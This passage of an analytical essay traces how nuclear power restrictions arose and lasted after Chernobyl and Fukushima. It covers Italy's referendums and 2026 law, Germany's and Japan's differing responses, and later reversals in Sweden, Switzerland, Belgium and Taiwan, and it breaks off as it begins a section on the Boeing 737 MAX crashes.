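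Opponents of nuclear power had already requested a referendum in 1980, on parts of the 1975 law on siting nuclear stations. Italy's constitutional court, the Corte costituzionale, which decides whether each referendum is admissible, rejected the request in 1981. The historian Wilko Graf von Hardenberg, writing for the Environment & Society Portal in 2011, names the small Radical Party among those calling for a referendum by the end of the 1970s. He thinks only the fear of the radioactive cloud from Chernobyl gave the idea enough political momentum.

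Environmental associations, the Greens, the Communist youth organisation and several parties of the left started a new campaign immediately after Chernobyl and collected the signatures during 1986. They had been refining their proposal for most of a decade, so it was ready when what Kingdon calls a policy window opened. This time the Constitutional Court admitted the questions. It decided on 16 January 1987 and published its reasons on 3 February in *Sentenza 25/1987* (Corte costituzionale, 1987).

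The vote was due that spring, but the governing coalition broke up, partly over the referendums, and Italy held an early general election in June instead. Under the ordinary rules, an early election postpones a referendum by about a year, which would have pushed this one well into 1988. Parliament could have let that delay stand, giving the alarm more time to die down, but in August it passed a special law to bring the vote forward to the autumn.

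By the time of the referendum, few parties wanted to be seen defending reactors. The Socialists, who were in the governing coalition, and the Communists, who led the opposition, had traditionally favoured nuclear power, but both now backed the campaign against it. The Christian Democrats, the largest party, feared losing votes and left the matter to their supporters' consciences. A national energy conference earlier in 1987 had broadly supported continuing the nuclear programme, but this made little difference.

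Italians voted on 8 and 9 November 1987, just over eighteen months after the accident. Turnout was about 65 per cent, low for Italy at the time, since nearly nine in ten had voted in June. *E'NATO IL SUPERPARTITO DI CHI NON VA A VOTARE* (la Repubblica, 1987) called the people who stayed at home a "superparty". Turnout is a poor measure of how much alarm remained, because the same ballot carried two questions about judges and the prosecution of ministers.

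### What the three questions repealed

| Provision put to the vote | Share voting to repeal |
|---|---|
| The CIPE's power to choose a nuclear site when local authorities had not decided in time | 80.57% |
| Payments to towns and regions that hosted power stations | 79.71% |
| ENEL's right to take part in nuclear plants abroad | 71.86% |

These final figures come from Giornale di Brescia's *Perché il nucleare può tornare dopo due referendum che hanno detto «no»*, an October 2026 article on the legal force of Italy's nuclear votes. On two of the three questions, 80 per cent of those who voted opposed nuclear power. Turnout was 65 per cent, so they made up roughly half of the electorate. The usual summary, that 80 per cent of Italians voted against nuclear power, omits the third question and the people who did not vote.

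None of the three questions mentioned closing a reactor or prohibited a new one. The payments went to places that hosted power stations running on any fuel other than hydrocarbons, which in practice included coal as well as nuclear fuel, according to the legal publisher Certifico's *I referendum abrogativi nucleare del 1987*. A voter who read the questions literally could have voted yes to all three and still expected ENEL to finish the reactors it was building, provided the local authorities agreed.

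The repeal removed the CIPE's power and the payments, the government's two tools for getting a reactor built in an unwilling town, so it was a practical obstacle as well as a symbol. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987), a news summary published that week, described the repealed laws as essential to further progress in the nuclear programme. The president had 120 days to abolish them.

### How governments closed the plants

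The government chose to end the programme, in steps over almost three years, although it could have written a new siting law. In December 1987 it closed the Latina station and stopped work on new reactors at Trino. It imposed a five-year moratorium, and from 1988 the national energy plan allowed no nuclear activity except research into "intrinsically safe" reactors. The government also decided to convert Montalto di Castro, an almost complete twin-reactor station north of Rome, to a conventional power station.

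That left Caorso and the old reactor at Trino. Caorso had stopped for refuelling in October 1986 and never restarted. In July 1990 the government decided to close both for good. (Banca d'Italia counts four stations as open at the time of the referendum, but the fourth, Garigliano, had not run since 1978.)

The moratorium drew little attention when it expired in the early 1990s. It no longer had any practical effect, because the plant closures had already turned a temporary pause into a lasting one, though no statute banned nuclear power then or later.

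These dates fit poorly with the claim that a restriction lasts only if somebody institutionalises it before attention fades. The vote came a year and a half after Chernobyl, and the final closures more than four years after it. As with the American emergency-planning rule, the process began during the alarm and finished long afterwards. Unlike the American process, the Italian one could not be quietly dropped once the signatures were in and the court had approved the questions. Opponents could only postpone the vote, and a national campaign on a fixed date was bound to bring the subject back into the news.

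### The rest of Europe

Opposition to new reactors rose sharply in most of western Europe in the weeks after Chernobyl. In many countries it fell over the next year or two, though generally not to its earlier level. National policies varied much more than the alarm did. France kept commissioning reactors, while the Netherlands shelved its plans for new ones. Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new plants in September 1990 and rejected a phase-out of existing ones the same day. In 2003 they declined to renew the moratorium.

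Chernobyl hardened opinion in Germany and Spain, but Banca d'Italia overstates the accident's influence when it lists a German phase-out and moratoria in Spain and Belgium among its effects. Spain had halted its main nuclear projects in 1984, two years before the accident, in large part because of debt. Germany's first phase-out law was passed in 2002, under a coalition that included the Greens, and is hard to describe as a response to alarm sixteen years after the accident.

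Italy was unusual in combining public alarm with a referendum process that ordinary voters could start and a nuclear industry too small to mount much opposition. The French public was also alarmed, but voters there could not start a referendum, and the nuclear industry was large enough to oppose restrictions.

### The revival and the vote of June 2011

The repeal concerning foreign ventures was the first of the three to be reversed. A 2004 law allowed Italian companies to enter joint ventures in nuclear plants abroad, and ENEL, by then partly private, soon bought control of companies with reactors in Slovakia and Spain. Italy held no second referendum on the change, and there was little protest.

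Plans to build nuclear plants in Italy took longer to return. Silvio Berlusconi's government announced in May 2008 that construction would begin within five years, and later set a target of 25 per cent of electricity from nuclear power by 2030. Parliament passed the necessary laws between 2008 and 2010. Enel and the French utility EDF formed a company to study building at least four large reactors, with the first due to start operating in 2020. Three southern regions banned nuclear plants from their territory, but the constitutional court struck down the bans in November 2010.

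An opposition party had meanwhile collected signatures for a referendum to repeal the new laws. The Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 28/2011* (2011) admitted the question on 12 January 2011, two months before the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Italy was therefore already going to vote on nuclear power that spring, and accounts that attribute the second referendum to the second accident have the order wrong.

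Fukushima changed the government's view of its chances. In late March it approved a moratorium of at least a year. It then had parliament repeal the nuclear provisions while leaving open a return to them, which seemed to leave nothing to vote on. Berlusconi openly explained the purpose at a press conference in April, saying that a vote held then would rule out nuclear power for many years, and that the public might consider it more calmly after a year or two. His reasoning matched Birkland's theoretical argument that opponents of change gain from delay after a disaster.

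The manoeuvre failed because the Court of Cassation, which supervises referendums, rewrote the question to fit the amended law, and the constitutional court let the referendum go ahead. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the judges found that the new question had a clear aim: to keep nuclear power out of the country's energy production.

On 12 and 13 June 2011, 94.05 per cent of valid votes, 25.6 million of them, were for repeal. Turnout mattered more than that margin, because the result would count only if more than half of the electorate voted, which gave supporters of nuclear power a reason to stay at home. Turnout reached 54.79 per cent. No abrogative referendum had passed the threshold since 1995, so Fukushima may well have brought out the voters needed to pass it. But the other three questions on the ballot also attracted voters. Two were on water services and one was on a law that helped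 Berlusconi to avoid appearing at his own trials, and turnout on all four questions was almost identical.

### The law of September 2026

Parliament began to reopen the subject in May 2023 with a motion urging the government to consider nuclear power. The cabinet approved a bill in October 2025. The Chamber of Deputies passed it on 4 June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, with eight abstentions, and the government hoped for Senate approval before the summer recess, according to World Nuclear News' *Italian bill on nuclear energy progressing through parliament*. The Senate gave final approval on 23 September by 81 votes to 51, with seven abstentions.

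Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni said that Italy again had a framework of rules for producing nuclear energy after almost forty years, according to LaPresse's *Nucleare, via libera definitivo al ddl delega. Pichetto* (2026). The rules have yet to be written, because the measure is an enabling law, in which parliament sets out principles and leaves the government to write the detailed decrees. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that the law authorises no plant and names no site. The government has twelve months from the law's entry into force to produce the decrees, and on 24 September the law still needed the president's signature and official publication. The energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, promised the decrees by the end of 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ddl nucleare*, and has spoken of the first plants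 in 2033 or 2034.

Senato della Repubblica's *Delega al Governo in materia di energia nucleare sostenibile* (2026), as printed for the upper house, requires the government to define when a region must give its agreement and how the state may act in a region's place. It also provides for compensation to the areas that host plants, this time at the developers' expense. Parliament faced the same problem of local consent in 1983, and voters repealed earlier versions of both the state's power and the compensation in 1987.

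Whether that is lawful depends on how different the new versions are. Giornale di Brescia cites a 2012 ruling on local public services, in which the constitutional court held that parliament may not bring back in substance what voters have repealed. Parliament may still legislate on the same subject, and the court set no number of years after which a referendum no longer restricts it. The court considers the content of the new rules and what has changed since the vote. The government prefers small modular reactors, which are still mostly at the design or prototype stage, and this helps its case because supporters can argue that voters have never rejected them.

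Public opinion has softened, though the polls do not show a settled majority. A 2023 survey for Radiant Energy Group, a consultancy, found 39 per cent in favour of nuclear energy and 36 per cent against. In June 2026 the polling firm YouTrend found that 46 per cent valued its contribution to energy independence, 47 per cent feared the waste and 42 per cent feared accidents, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Nucleare*. Younger people seem keener; someone who was 24 in June 2026 was about nine at the time of Fukushima. Secolo d'Italia's *Altro che il “no grazie” dei comunisti* (2026) puts support at 64.1 per cent among those aged 18 to 24 and 65.3 per cent among those aged 25 to 34, but the newspaper is right-wing and was arguing for the bill.

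A third referendum is possible. Alfonso Pecoraro Scanio, a former environment minister, called for one in June, according to Italpress' *Pecoraro Scanio "A 15 anni dalla vittoria nuovo referendum contro nucleare* (2026). Pichetto Fratin responded to such talk by saying he did not fear a vote, according to Sky TG24's *Pichetto Fratin* (2026). Nobody appears to have filed a formal request, but a referendum could follow the decrees, according to QuiFinanza's *Il ritorno del nucleare avverrà anche senza referendum* (2026). Italian law forbids filing a request in the last year of a parliament or in the six months after an election is called. A general election is due in 2027, so a vote before 2028 is very unlikely. Campaigners would also need more than half of the electorate to turn out, probably without a recent accident to raise public alarm.

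### Sweden's phase-out date

Sweden voted on nuclear power on 23 March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot would eventually end nuclear power. Two allowed the country to complete and use up to twelve reactors, and together they won about 58 per cent of the vote. The third, which won just under 39 per cent, would have closed the six operating reactors within ten years. The referendum was advisory, but parliament responded by setting a 2010 deadline for closing the last reactor.

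Sweden then finished the other six reactors, so by 1985 it had twice as many as when it voted to phase them out. They soon supplied nearly half of its electricity. Closing them became more expensive every year, as Downs would have expected, and the politicians who had set the closure date would be out of office when it arrived.

Chernobyl revived Sweden's plan to shut its last reactor by 2010. Parts of Sweden received more fallout than most of Italy did, and in 1988 parliament decided to close two reactors in the mid-1990s. The main parties abandoned those early closures in 1991, and parliament dropped the 2010 deadline in 1997, though the government closed the two reactors at Barsebäck in 1999 and 2005. In June 2010, parliament voted by a majority of two to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. The change took effect ten weeks before Fukushima and remained in force afterwards.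 Sweden has since removed its limit on the number of reactors, and Banca d'Italia puts the nuclear share of its electricity at 29 per cent.

### Why the Italian result lasted longer

The referendum explains less about why Italy's nuclear restrictions lasted than people often assume. Voters repealed three provisions on the same day and with the same legal force, yet the repeal concerning foreign ventures had lost its effect within seventeen years. Enel wanted to buy reactors abroad, and no Italian town had to live next to them. The vote probably did make politicians more cautious about building reactors at home, since they didn't try until 2008. But Sweden also held a referendum, and it slowed politicians there much less.

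The plant closures seem to be the larger cause. An Italian government that wanted nuclear power had to find sites, create a regulator, train engineers, borrow billions and overcome any local opposition before it could generate any power, whereas a Swedish one only had to let working reactors keep running. Enel bought into the French reactor at Flamanville in 2007 partly to rebuild skills that Italy had lost. Italy still has no national repository for the waste from its old plants because no suitable area has volunteered to take it. The closures also removed the people who would have defended the plants, and by 1999 the state had transferred what remained to a company whose job was to dismantle it.

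Italy could close its plants easily because it had so few. It is therefore hard to tell how much the vote mattered, since a country that got 4.6 per cent of its electricity from reactors might have gradually given them up without one. The World Nuclear Association blames the phase-out for major costs to the Italian economy and for high electricity prices. Italy imports a lot of electricity, some of it nuclear, but the association's comparison leaves out what the unbuilt reactors would have cost.

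Fukushima almost certainly helped to end Italy's nuclear revival, which might have failed anyway. Enel planned to build the same type of reactor as Flamanville's, which cost more than three times the original estimate and opened eleven years late. Enel pulled out of Flamanville in December 2012, when the estimate had reached €8.5 billion. If too few Italians had voted in the June 2011 referendum for it to be valid, the laws of 2008 to 2010 would have remained in force, but the country might still have no reactors. Sweden kept most of its plants despite two foreign accidents, which also suggests that Fukushima may not have been decisive.

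The closure of Caorso and Trino in July 1990 therefore probably did the most to make the restriction last. It came more than four years after Chernobyl, without a new accident to prompt it, and did not require a large majority or a frightened public. Both reactors had already been idle for years.

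## Fukushima and the different paths of Japan and Germany

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off north-eastern Japan cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear station, and about fifty minutes later a tsunami flooded most of its emergency generators. The operators could no longer cool the fuel. Three of the six reactors melted down, hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings around them, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

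Italy had no working reactors to close, but Germany had seventeen and Japan had fifty-four. Germany, some 9,000 kilometres from the accident, passed a law that summer setting closing dates for its reactors, and shut the last one in April 2023. Japan never legislated an end to nuclear power, and by late 2026 it had restarted fifteen reactors. But from 2012 until the end of the decade, Germany's reactors produced more electricity than Japan's, because most of Japan's stood idle.

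### Germany's closing dates

In October 2010, five months before the accident, the German parliament voted to let the country's reactors run longer, by eight years for the oldest and fourteen for the rest. Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended that extension on 14 March 2011. The next day she and the premiers of the states with reactors announced that the seven oldest would shut for three months. An eighth reactor, Krümmel, was already out of service after a series of faults.

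This moratorium had a weak legal basis. The government relied on a clause that lets the authorities stop a reactor when it poses a danger, although nothing about the German plants had changed since the week before. RWE, which owned the Biblis plant, sued the state of Hesse and won in 2013, partly because officials had not given the company a hearing. The ruling could not reopen Biblis, because parliament had already replaced the moratorium with a statute.

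The Bundestag, the lower house, passed that statute on 30 June 2011 by 513 votes to 79, just under sixteen weeks after the accident. It ended the right of the eight idle reactors to generate power and gave each of the other nine a shutdown deadline between 2015 and the end of 2022. Before the vote, on 27 March, Merkel's Christian Democrats had lost Baden-Württemberg, a state they had governed since 1953, to a coalition led by the Greens. In May an ethics commission appointed by Merkel had advised that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade.

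The operators also challenged the statute, with less success. In 2016 the constitutional court upheld the closing dates but found that the companies deserved some compensation. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion. The settlement ended their lawsuits and removed most of their reason to keep opposing the statute.

### Whether Germany had already decided

One objection is that Germany was leaving nuclear power anyway. Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd. Żałują decyzji sprzed 25 lat. "Nieodwracalna* (2026) dates the decision to 11 June 2001, when Gerhard Schröder's government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed a gradual exit with the operators. The resulting 2002 law banned new plants and limited how much more electricity each existing reactor could generate, based on a working life of about 32 years. Under those limits, the last reactors would have closed in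 the early 2020s, as they did.

The objection is right about the end date, but it leaves out the 2010 extension. Under the law in force when the earthquake struck, the last German reactors could have run until the mid-2030s. The Social Democrats and Greens had promised to reverse the extension if they returned to power, and they might have managed it. But Merkel won the next election, in 2013, and remained chancellor until 2021. The accident therefore probably brought the end forward by about a decade compared with the 2010 law, but it changed little compared with the 2002 law except that eight reactors shut at once.

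Germany therefore adopted much the same restriction twice, once without a recent accident and once during the alarm. The 2002 law lasted eight years before a new government weakened it. The Christian Democrats and Free Democrats had voted against it. While operators waited for those parties to win, they could postpone a reactor's closure by running it less or by transferring allowances from another plant. The 2011 law set calendar dates for closures, which operators could not postpone by these methods, and both parties voted for it. After that, no large party had an interest in repealing it.

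This is fairly good evidence that a law passed during the alarm is harder to undo, though the comparison is imperfect. By 2011 Germany had nine more years of experience with wind and solar power, and the operators had less to lose. There was also political support for an exit before the alarm. German campaigners had opposed reactors since the 1970s, the Greens had already written one exit law, and the extension was only months old.

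### Why the energy crisis did not save the last reactors

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and cut its gas deliveries to Germany over the following months. German opinion on nuclear power had turned by the summer. In August, the broadcaster ARD's monthly poll found that only 15 per cent of Germans wanted the last three reactors to close at the end of the year as planned. Another 41 per cent wanted them to run for a few extra months, and a further 41 per cent wanted to use nuclear power in the longer term.

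Chancellor Olaf Scholz imposed a compromise on his coalition partners that kept the reactors running for three and a half more months, until 15 April 2023. The Free Democrats had wanted a longer extension, and the Greens had wanted hardly any. The reactors shut down on the night of the deadline. In an ARD poll that month, 59 per cent called the closure wrong and 34 per cent called it right.

The statute mattered because it made closure the default. Supporters of nuclear power needed a majority for a new law, which the Greens could block by withholding their votes. The operators had also spent eleven years preparing for a fixed closing date. They had ordered no new fuel, which takes a year or more to obtain, and had let staff go or retrained them for dismantling. The three reactors' last full safety reviews dated from 2009, since plants so close to closing did not have to repeat them. The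 reactors supplied only about 6 per cent of Germany's electricity in 2022, so keeping them open would have eased the gas shortage only slightly.

Every month of dismantling since then has made a return more expensive. The far-right party Alternative for Germany proposed restarting reactors in March 2026, and the generation that had campaigned against them objected, according to CNA's *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路* (2026). In June, a group of former plant managers and other specialists told the government that a restart was technically feasible and sensible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). A restart is probably feasible at some of the newest plants, but their owners have shown no interest, and demolition crews brought down the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in October 2025. Friedrich Merz, chancellor since May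 2025, has called the exit a serious strategic mistake, but Germany still has no reactor in operation.

Other governments had taken Germany as a model. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) reports that a Spanish representative of a clean-energy trade association said in 2024 that Spain was following Germany in planning to close its reactors, which supplied about a fifth of its electricity. Conservative parties that favour nuclear power won Spain's general election in late November 2026, although energy was not the main issue.

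### What Japan put into law

In 2010 Japan planned to get nearly half of its electricity from nuclear power by 2030. The accident ended that plan, and within fourteen months, by 5 May 2012, every reactor in the country had stopped. Japanese reactors have to shut for inspection about every thirteen months, and after the accident the governors of their host prefectures would not agree to restarts, so the reactors stopped one by one without any law requiring a national shutdown.

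The Hamaoka plant stopped earlier. It stands on the coast south-west of Tokyo, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. On 6 May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu Electric to shut it down. He had no legal power to order this, but the company complied within days.

In June 2012, fifteen months after the accident, Japan's parliament passed a law creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) to replace an agency that had been part of the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. The same law limited reactors to forty years of operation, with a single extension of up to twenty years if the NRA approved. The NRA's new safety standards, which took effect in July 2013, required protection against larger earthquakes and tsunamis, more backup power and defences against terrorist attack. They also applied to existing reactors, whose owners could previously treat such upgrades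 as voluntary.

Public attention in Japan had not yet faded fifteen months after the accident, by which time it would have faded after most accidents. Tens of thousands of people gathered outside the prime minister's office on Friday evenings that summer to protest against the restart of two reactors at Ohi, in Fukui prefecture. The time available to act before attention fades can therefore differ considerably between countries after the same accident.

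The government of Kan's successor, Yoshihiko Noda, also tried to end nuclear power. In August 2012 it brought 285 people together for a weekend of briefings and discussion, and the share who preferred a future without nuclear power rose from about 33 to 47 per cent. The next month a council of ministers adopted the goal of phasing out nuclear power in the 2030s. Business groups objected, as did the prefecture of Aomori, which stores much of the country's spent fuel on the understanding that it will be reprocessed. On 19 September the cabinet resolved only to take the strategy into account in later policy, without adopting it.

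The Liberal Democratic Party won the general election that December. The new prime minister, Shinzo Abe, ordered a review of the goal, and his energy plan of April 2014 described nuclear power as an important source of electricity. This change did not require Parliament to repeal anything. The NRA and the forty-year limit, which date from the same few months, stayed in place because removing them would have required a vote.

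The contrast fits the claim about institutionalising restrictions early but doesn't prove it. The Liberal Democrats had voted for the regulator while in opposition and had never wanted a phase-out. Noda needed their votes to pass laws in the upper house, so a statute ending nuclear power would probably have failed in 2012 even at the height of the protests. The phase-out goal may have remained informal and then lapsed because it lacked support.

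### Governors and judges

Once the new standards took effect, a Japanese utility needed the NRA's approval to restart a reactor and, in practice, the consent of the governor and the host town. No statute requires that consent. It comes from custom and from safety agreements between utilities and local governments, both of which predate the accident.

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Niigata prefecture, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity, shows how long a restart can take. Its owner, TEPCO, also ran Fukushima Daiichi. The NRA approved two of the plant's reactors under the new standards in December 2017, but Niigata's governor did not consent until November 2025. TEPCO caused part of the delay through security lapses, which led the NRA to bar it from operating the plant between 2021 and 2023. Unit 6 restarted in January 2026, after thirteen years and ten months offline.

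Japanese courts could stop a reactor that everyone else had approved. In March 2016 the Otsu District Court barred two reactors at Takahama from operating. One was running at the time, and it was the first working reactor that a Japanese court had halted by injunction. The residents who brought the case lived in the neighbouring prefecture, whose consent the utility had not needed. A higher court lifted the order a year later. The Hiroshima High Court stopped a reactor at Ikata for nine months from December 2017 and for fourteen months from January 2020. In 2021 a court in Mito blocked the restart of the Tokai 2 reactor because local governments had no workable plan for evacuating the more than 900,000 people who live within thirty kilometres.

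None of the injunctions at Takahama and Ikata lasted more than fourteen months, and utilities won many other cases. But one sympathetic court was enough to stop a reactor, so a utility had to keep winning to run it. Residents could also win without the support of a frightened public, and some of their greatest successes came five or more years after the accident.

Hamaoka is a harder case for the claim. Kan's informal request shut the plant, but the standards and the regulator have kept it shut for most of the fifteen years since. The request had no legal force, and his party lost power the following year. From 2013, Chubu Electric needed the NRA's approval, which it applied for and never received. In January 2026 it emerged that the company had falsified earthquake data. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), published by the website Nippon.com, reports that in July the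 NRA accused the company of trying to hide data after the investigation had begun. On 14 September the company announced that its president and chairman would resign, and withdrew its application to restart two reactors.

### The operating limit and the restarts

In May 2023 Japan's parliament loosened the forty-year limit. A reactor can now run for more than sixty years, because time spent idle for safety reviews or court orders no longer counts. A reactor that stood idle for ten years after the accident could in principle run until it was seventy. The law also moved the decision on extensions from the NRA to the industry ministry, though the NRA must still check that old reactors are safe. The NRA's commissioners, who usually agree, approved their part of the change by four votes to one. The dissenter, a geologist, said no new scientific finding justified it.

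The original limit had lasted eleven years, longer than the government that introduced it. During that time utilities closed several older reactors because upgrading them for a short remaining life would have cost too much, and the 2023 law does not reopen them. The standards have lasted longer. In November 2024 the NRA refused a restart for the first time, for a reactor at Tsuruga that may sit above an active fault.

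By the autumn of 2026, fifteen of the thirty-three reactors that Japan still counts as operable had restarted. The government's energy plan of February 2025 called for making the most of existing plants, partly to supply data centres, and in July 2026 it announced a policy of replacing between two and five reactors by the 2040s. Progress remains slow. In September, Proctor (2026), *Reactor Restart Rekindling Japan's Nuclear Renaissance*, gave an optimistic account in the trade magazine POWER, while Ziegler (2026), *Japans Atomkraftpläne geraten nach neuen Problemen ins Stocken*, described plans stalled by delays and the falsified data. In November, TEPCO postponed the restart of a second reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa after finding a problem with construction work, according to Paraskova (2026), *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*.

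### How long opposition lasted

Within a month of the accident, the polling network WIN-Gallup International asked people in 47 countries for their current view of nuclear power and their view before the accident. In Japan 39 per cent were in favour, while 62 per cent recalled having been in favour before. The recalled figure is a poor measure of earlier support because people tend to adjust their recollections. Tsujikawa, Tsuchida and Shiotani (2016), in *Changes in the Factors Influencing Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power Generation*, avoided relying on memory by comparing a nationwide online survey from November 2009 with one carried out after the accident, and also found a fall in support. Both surveys were cross-sectional, so they show the change in overall support but not which people changed their minds.

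The best evidence of how long alarm lasted in Japan comes from newspaper polls that repeated the same question. For most of a decade, about 30 per cent of people in the *Asahi Shimbun*'s polls favoured restarting reactors and between 50 and 60 per cent opposed it. In February 2022 the figures were 38 and 47 per cent. A year later, after the invasion of Ukraine and a steep rise in electricity bills, supporters outnumbered opponents in the polls for the first time since the accident, by 51 to 42 per cent. This last shift had a cause unrelated to reactor safety.

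In Britain, by contrast, opposition returned to normal within nine months. The pollster Ipsos MORI, working for the nuclear industry's trade association, found that 40 per cent of people viewed the industry favourably in late 2010, 28 per cent in June 2011 and 40 per cent again that December. Poortinga and researchers from Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies compared national surveys from before and after the accident in Britain and Japan. Support collapsed in Japan, while in Britain opposition was lower than in the earlier survey, according to PoliticsHome's *Where was the Fukushima effect*. Poortinga had expected Britain's reluctant acceptance of nuclear power to disappear. He suggested that people there blamed the accident on the earthquake and tsunami, which they did not expect at home.

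Distance is one possible explanation. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* analysed a survey of more than 23,000 people in 41 countries and found that support for nuclear power fell further in countries closer to Japan and in countries building new reactors. Press freedom made no difference, which is surprising if the media largely determine how people react to a focusing event. But the survey took place shortly after the accident, so it covers only the initial drop.

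After Fukushima, opposition to nuclear power rose and stayed high in Germany and Switzerland but changed only moderately or temporarily in Sweden, France and Britain, according to *Reconciling nuclear risk*, a British study. All five countries are about equally far from Fukushima, so distance does not explain the difference. German and Swiss opponents were better organised, and both countries were deciding the future of their reactors, which kept nuclear power under debate. In China, perceived risk had moved partway back to its earlier level three years after the accident, according to *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China*, but people were still more opposed than before to a nuclear plant in their own city.

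Switzerland has the most detailed evidence, because a panel study was under way when the accident happened. For *Acceptance of nuclear power*, Siegrist and Visschers (2013) surveyed the same 463 people in the German-speaking part of the country in autumn 2010, in March 2011 just after the accident, and again in October 2011. Acceptance fell moderately on average. Answers from the three rounds were highly correlated, so the people most in favour before the accident were generally still the most in favour afterwards. People seem to have interpreted the accident based on what they already believed.

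A moderate change in opinion mattered in Switzerland because the two sides had been close. In February 2011, a month before the accident, 51.2 per cent of voters in the canton of Berne had supported replacing an old reactor with a new one.

*Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2016) followed Swiss opinion for longer, with telephone surveys of 657 people in March 2012, 1,013 in March 2013 and 1,000 in the early summer of 2014. On a scale from 1 (in favour) to 4 (against), the average answer was 2.9 in the first two years and 2.8 in the third, a statistically significant but tiny change. Attitudes mostly did not recover, although coverage of the benefits of nuclear power in two leading newspapers had returned to about its earlier level less than a year after the accident. The surveys began a year after the accident and used a new sample each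 time, so they cannot show how much of the original fall in support remained.

### Switzerland's ban on new reactors

The Swiss government suspended three applications for new reactors on 14 March 2011 and decided in May not to replace the existing ones. Digges (2011), writing for the environmental group Bellona, expected the country to close all five of its reactors by 2035. But voters rejected a proposal for fixed closing dates in November 2016, and in May 2017, with 58 per cent in favour, they approved an energy act that banned new reactors and let the existing ones run for as long as they were safe.

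The Swiss ban became binding law more than six years after Fukushima, with no new accident to prompt it, which counts against a strict version of the claim about timing. It fits the looser version, because the government chose its course ten weeks after the accident, and the rest of the delay came from the slow Swiss process of drafting, parliamentary debate and popular vote.

The ban may not last ten years. Parliament voted on 18 June 2026 to lift it, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026). Opponents needed 50,000 signatures to force a referendum and handed in more than 131,800, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). The ban remains in force until the vote on 28 February 2027. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation* lists the Greens, the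 Social Democrats, the Liberal Greens and some members of the Centre party as opponents of new reactors.

### Belgium's repeal

Belgium's phase-out law dates from January 2003, eight years before Fukushima, although Kristiansen and colleagues name Belgium as one of three countries that decided to phase out nuclear power because of the accident. The objection about timing is therefore stronger for Belgium than for Germany. By 2015, parliament had amended the law to let three of the country's seven reactors run for ten more years.

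After the invasion of Ukraine, the Belgian government negotiated with the reactors' owner, the French company Engie, to keep the two newest running until 2035. In May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out law by a large majority. Engie still closed two older reactors later that year, because it had planned for those dates and no agreement existed to keep them open. Tihange 1 closed in September and Doel 2 in December, bringing the number shut to five of seven.

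The Belgian government is trying to buy all seven reactors because it wants to extend the lives of existing reactors and build new ones. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports that the two sides still disagreed about the price in November and gave themselves until 12 December. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws for a compulsory takeover in case the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026).

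### Taiwan's phase-out and its referendums

Taiwan's opposition to nuclear power also began well before 2011. Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026) traces it to the founding of the Democratic Progressive Party in 1986. Fukushima gave the cause many more supporters, and after large protests the government mothballed a nearly finished fourth plant in 2014. The Democratic Progressives won the presidency and parliament in 2016 and wrote into the Electricity Act a 2025 deadline for ending nuclear power.

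Voters repealed that deadline in a referendum in November 2018, but the phase-out continued. The operating licences of Taiwan's six reactors expired after forty years, and the government declined to extend them, citing strong public objection among its reasons. The last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, shut in May 2025. The restriction outlasted the clause that had made it law because an older rule required the reactors to close when their licences expired unless the government extended them.

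A few days before that last closure, the opposition parties, which now control parliament, had changed the licensing rule to let reactors run for sixty years. A referendum on restarting Maanshan in August 2025 won about 74 per cent of the vote but failed because turnout was so low that the votes in favour fell short of a quarter of the electorate. On 28 November 2026 a broader question, on abandoning the nuclear-free policy, passed with a smaller share of the vote, about 62 per cent. Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) puts turnout at 62.79 per cent, compared with 29.53 per cent in the earlier vote. The 2026 referendum was held on the same day as local elections, which probably explains most of the difference in turnout.

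The vote does not restart a reactor or repeal the remaining laws that commit Taiwan to a nuclear-free future, as World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) explains. In September, the regulator finished reviewing the restart plan for Maanshan, but the plant still needs safety assessments and further approvals. The cabinet said it respected the vote and would develop renewable energy faster.

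## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, passengers and certification reform

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX 8 belonging to Lion Air crashed into the sea thirteen minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX 8 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed another 157. Regulators grounded the model worldwide within days. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lifted its ban on 18 November 2020, and on 29 December American Airlines became the first airline in the United States to fly paying passengers on the MAX again.

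Airline passengers can often pick another flight, while people who live near a reactor can do little about it short of moving. Booking records can therefore show whether passengers acted on the fears they described to pollsters.

### The software and the people who approved it

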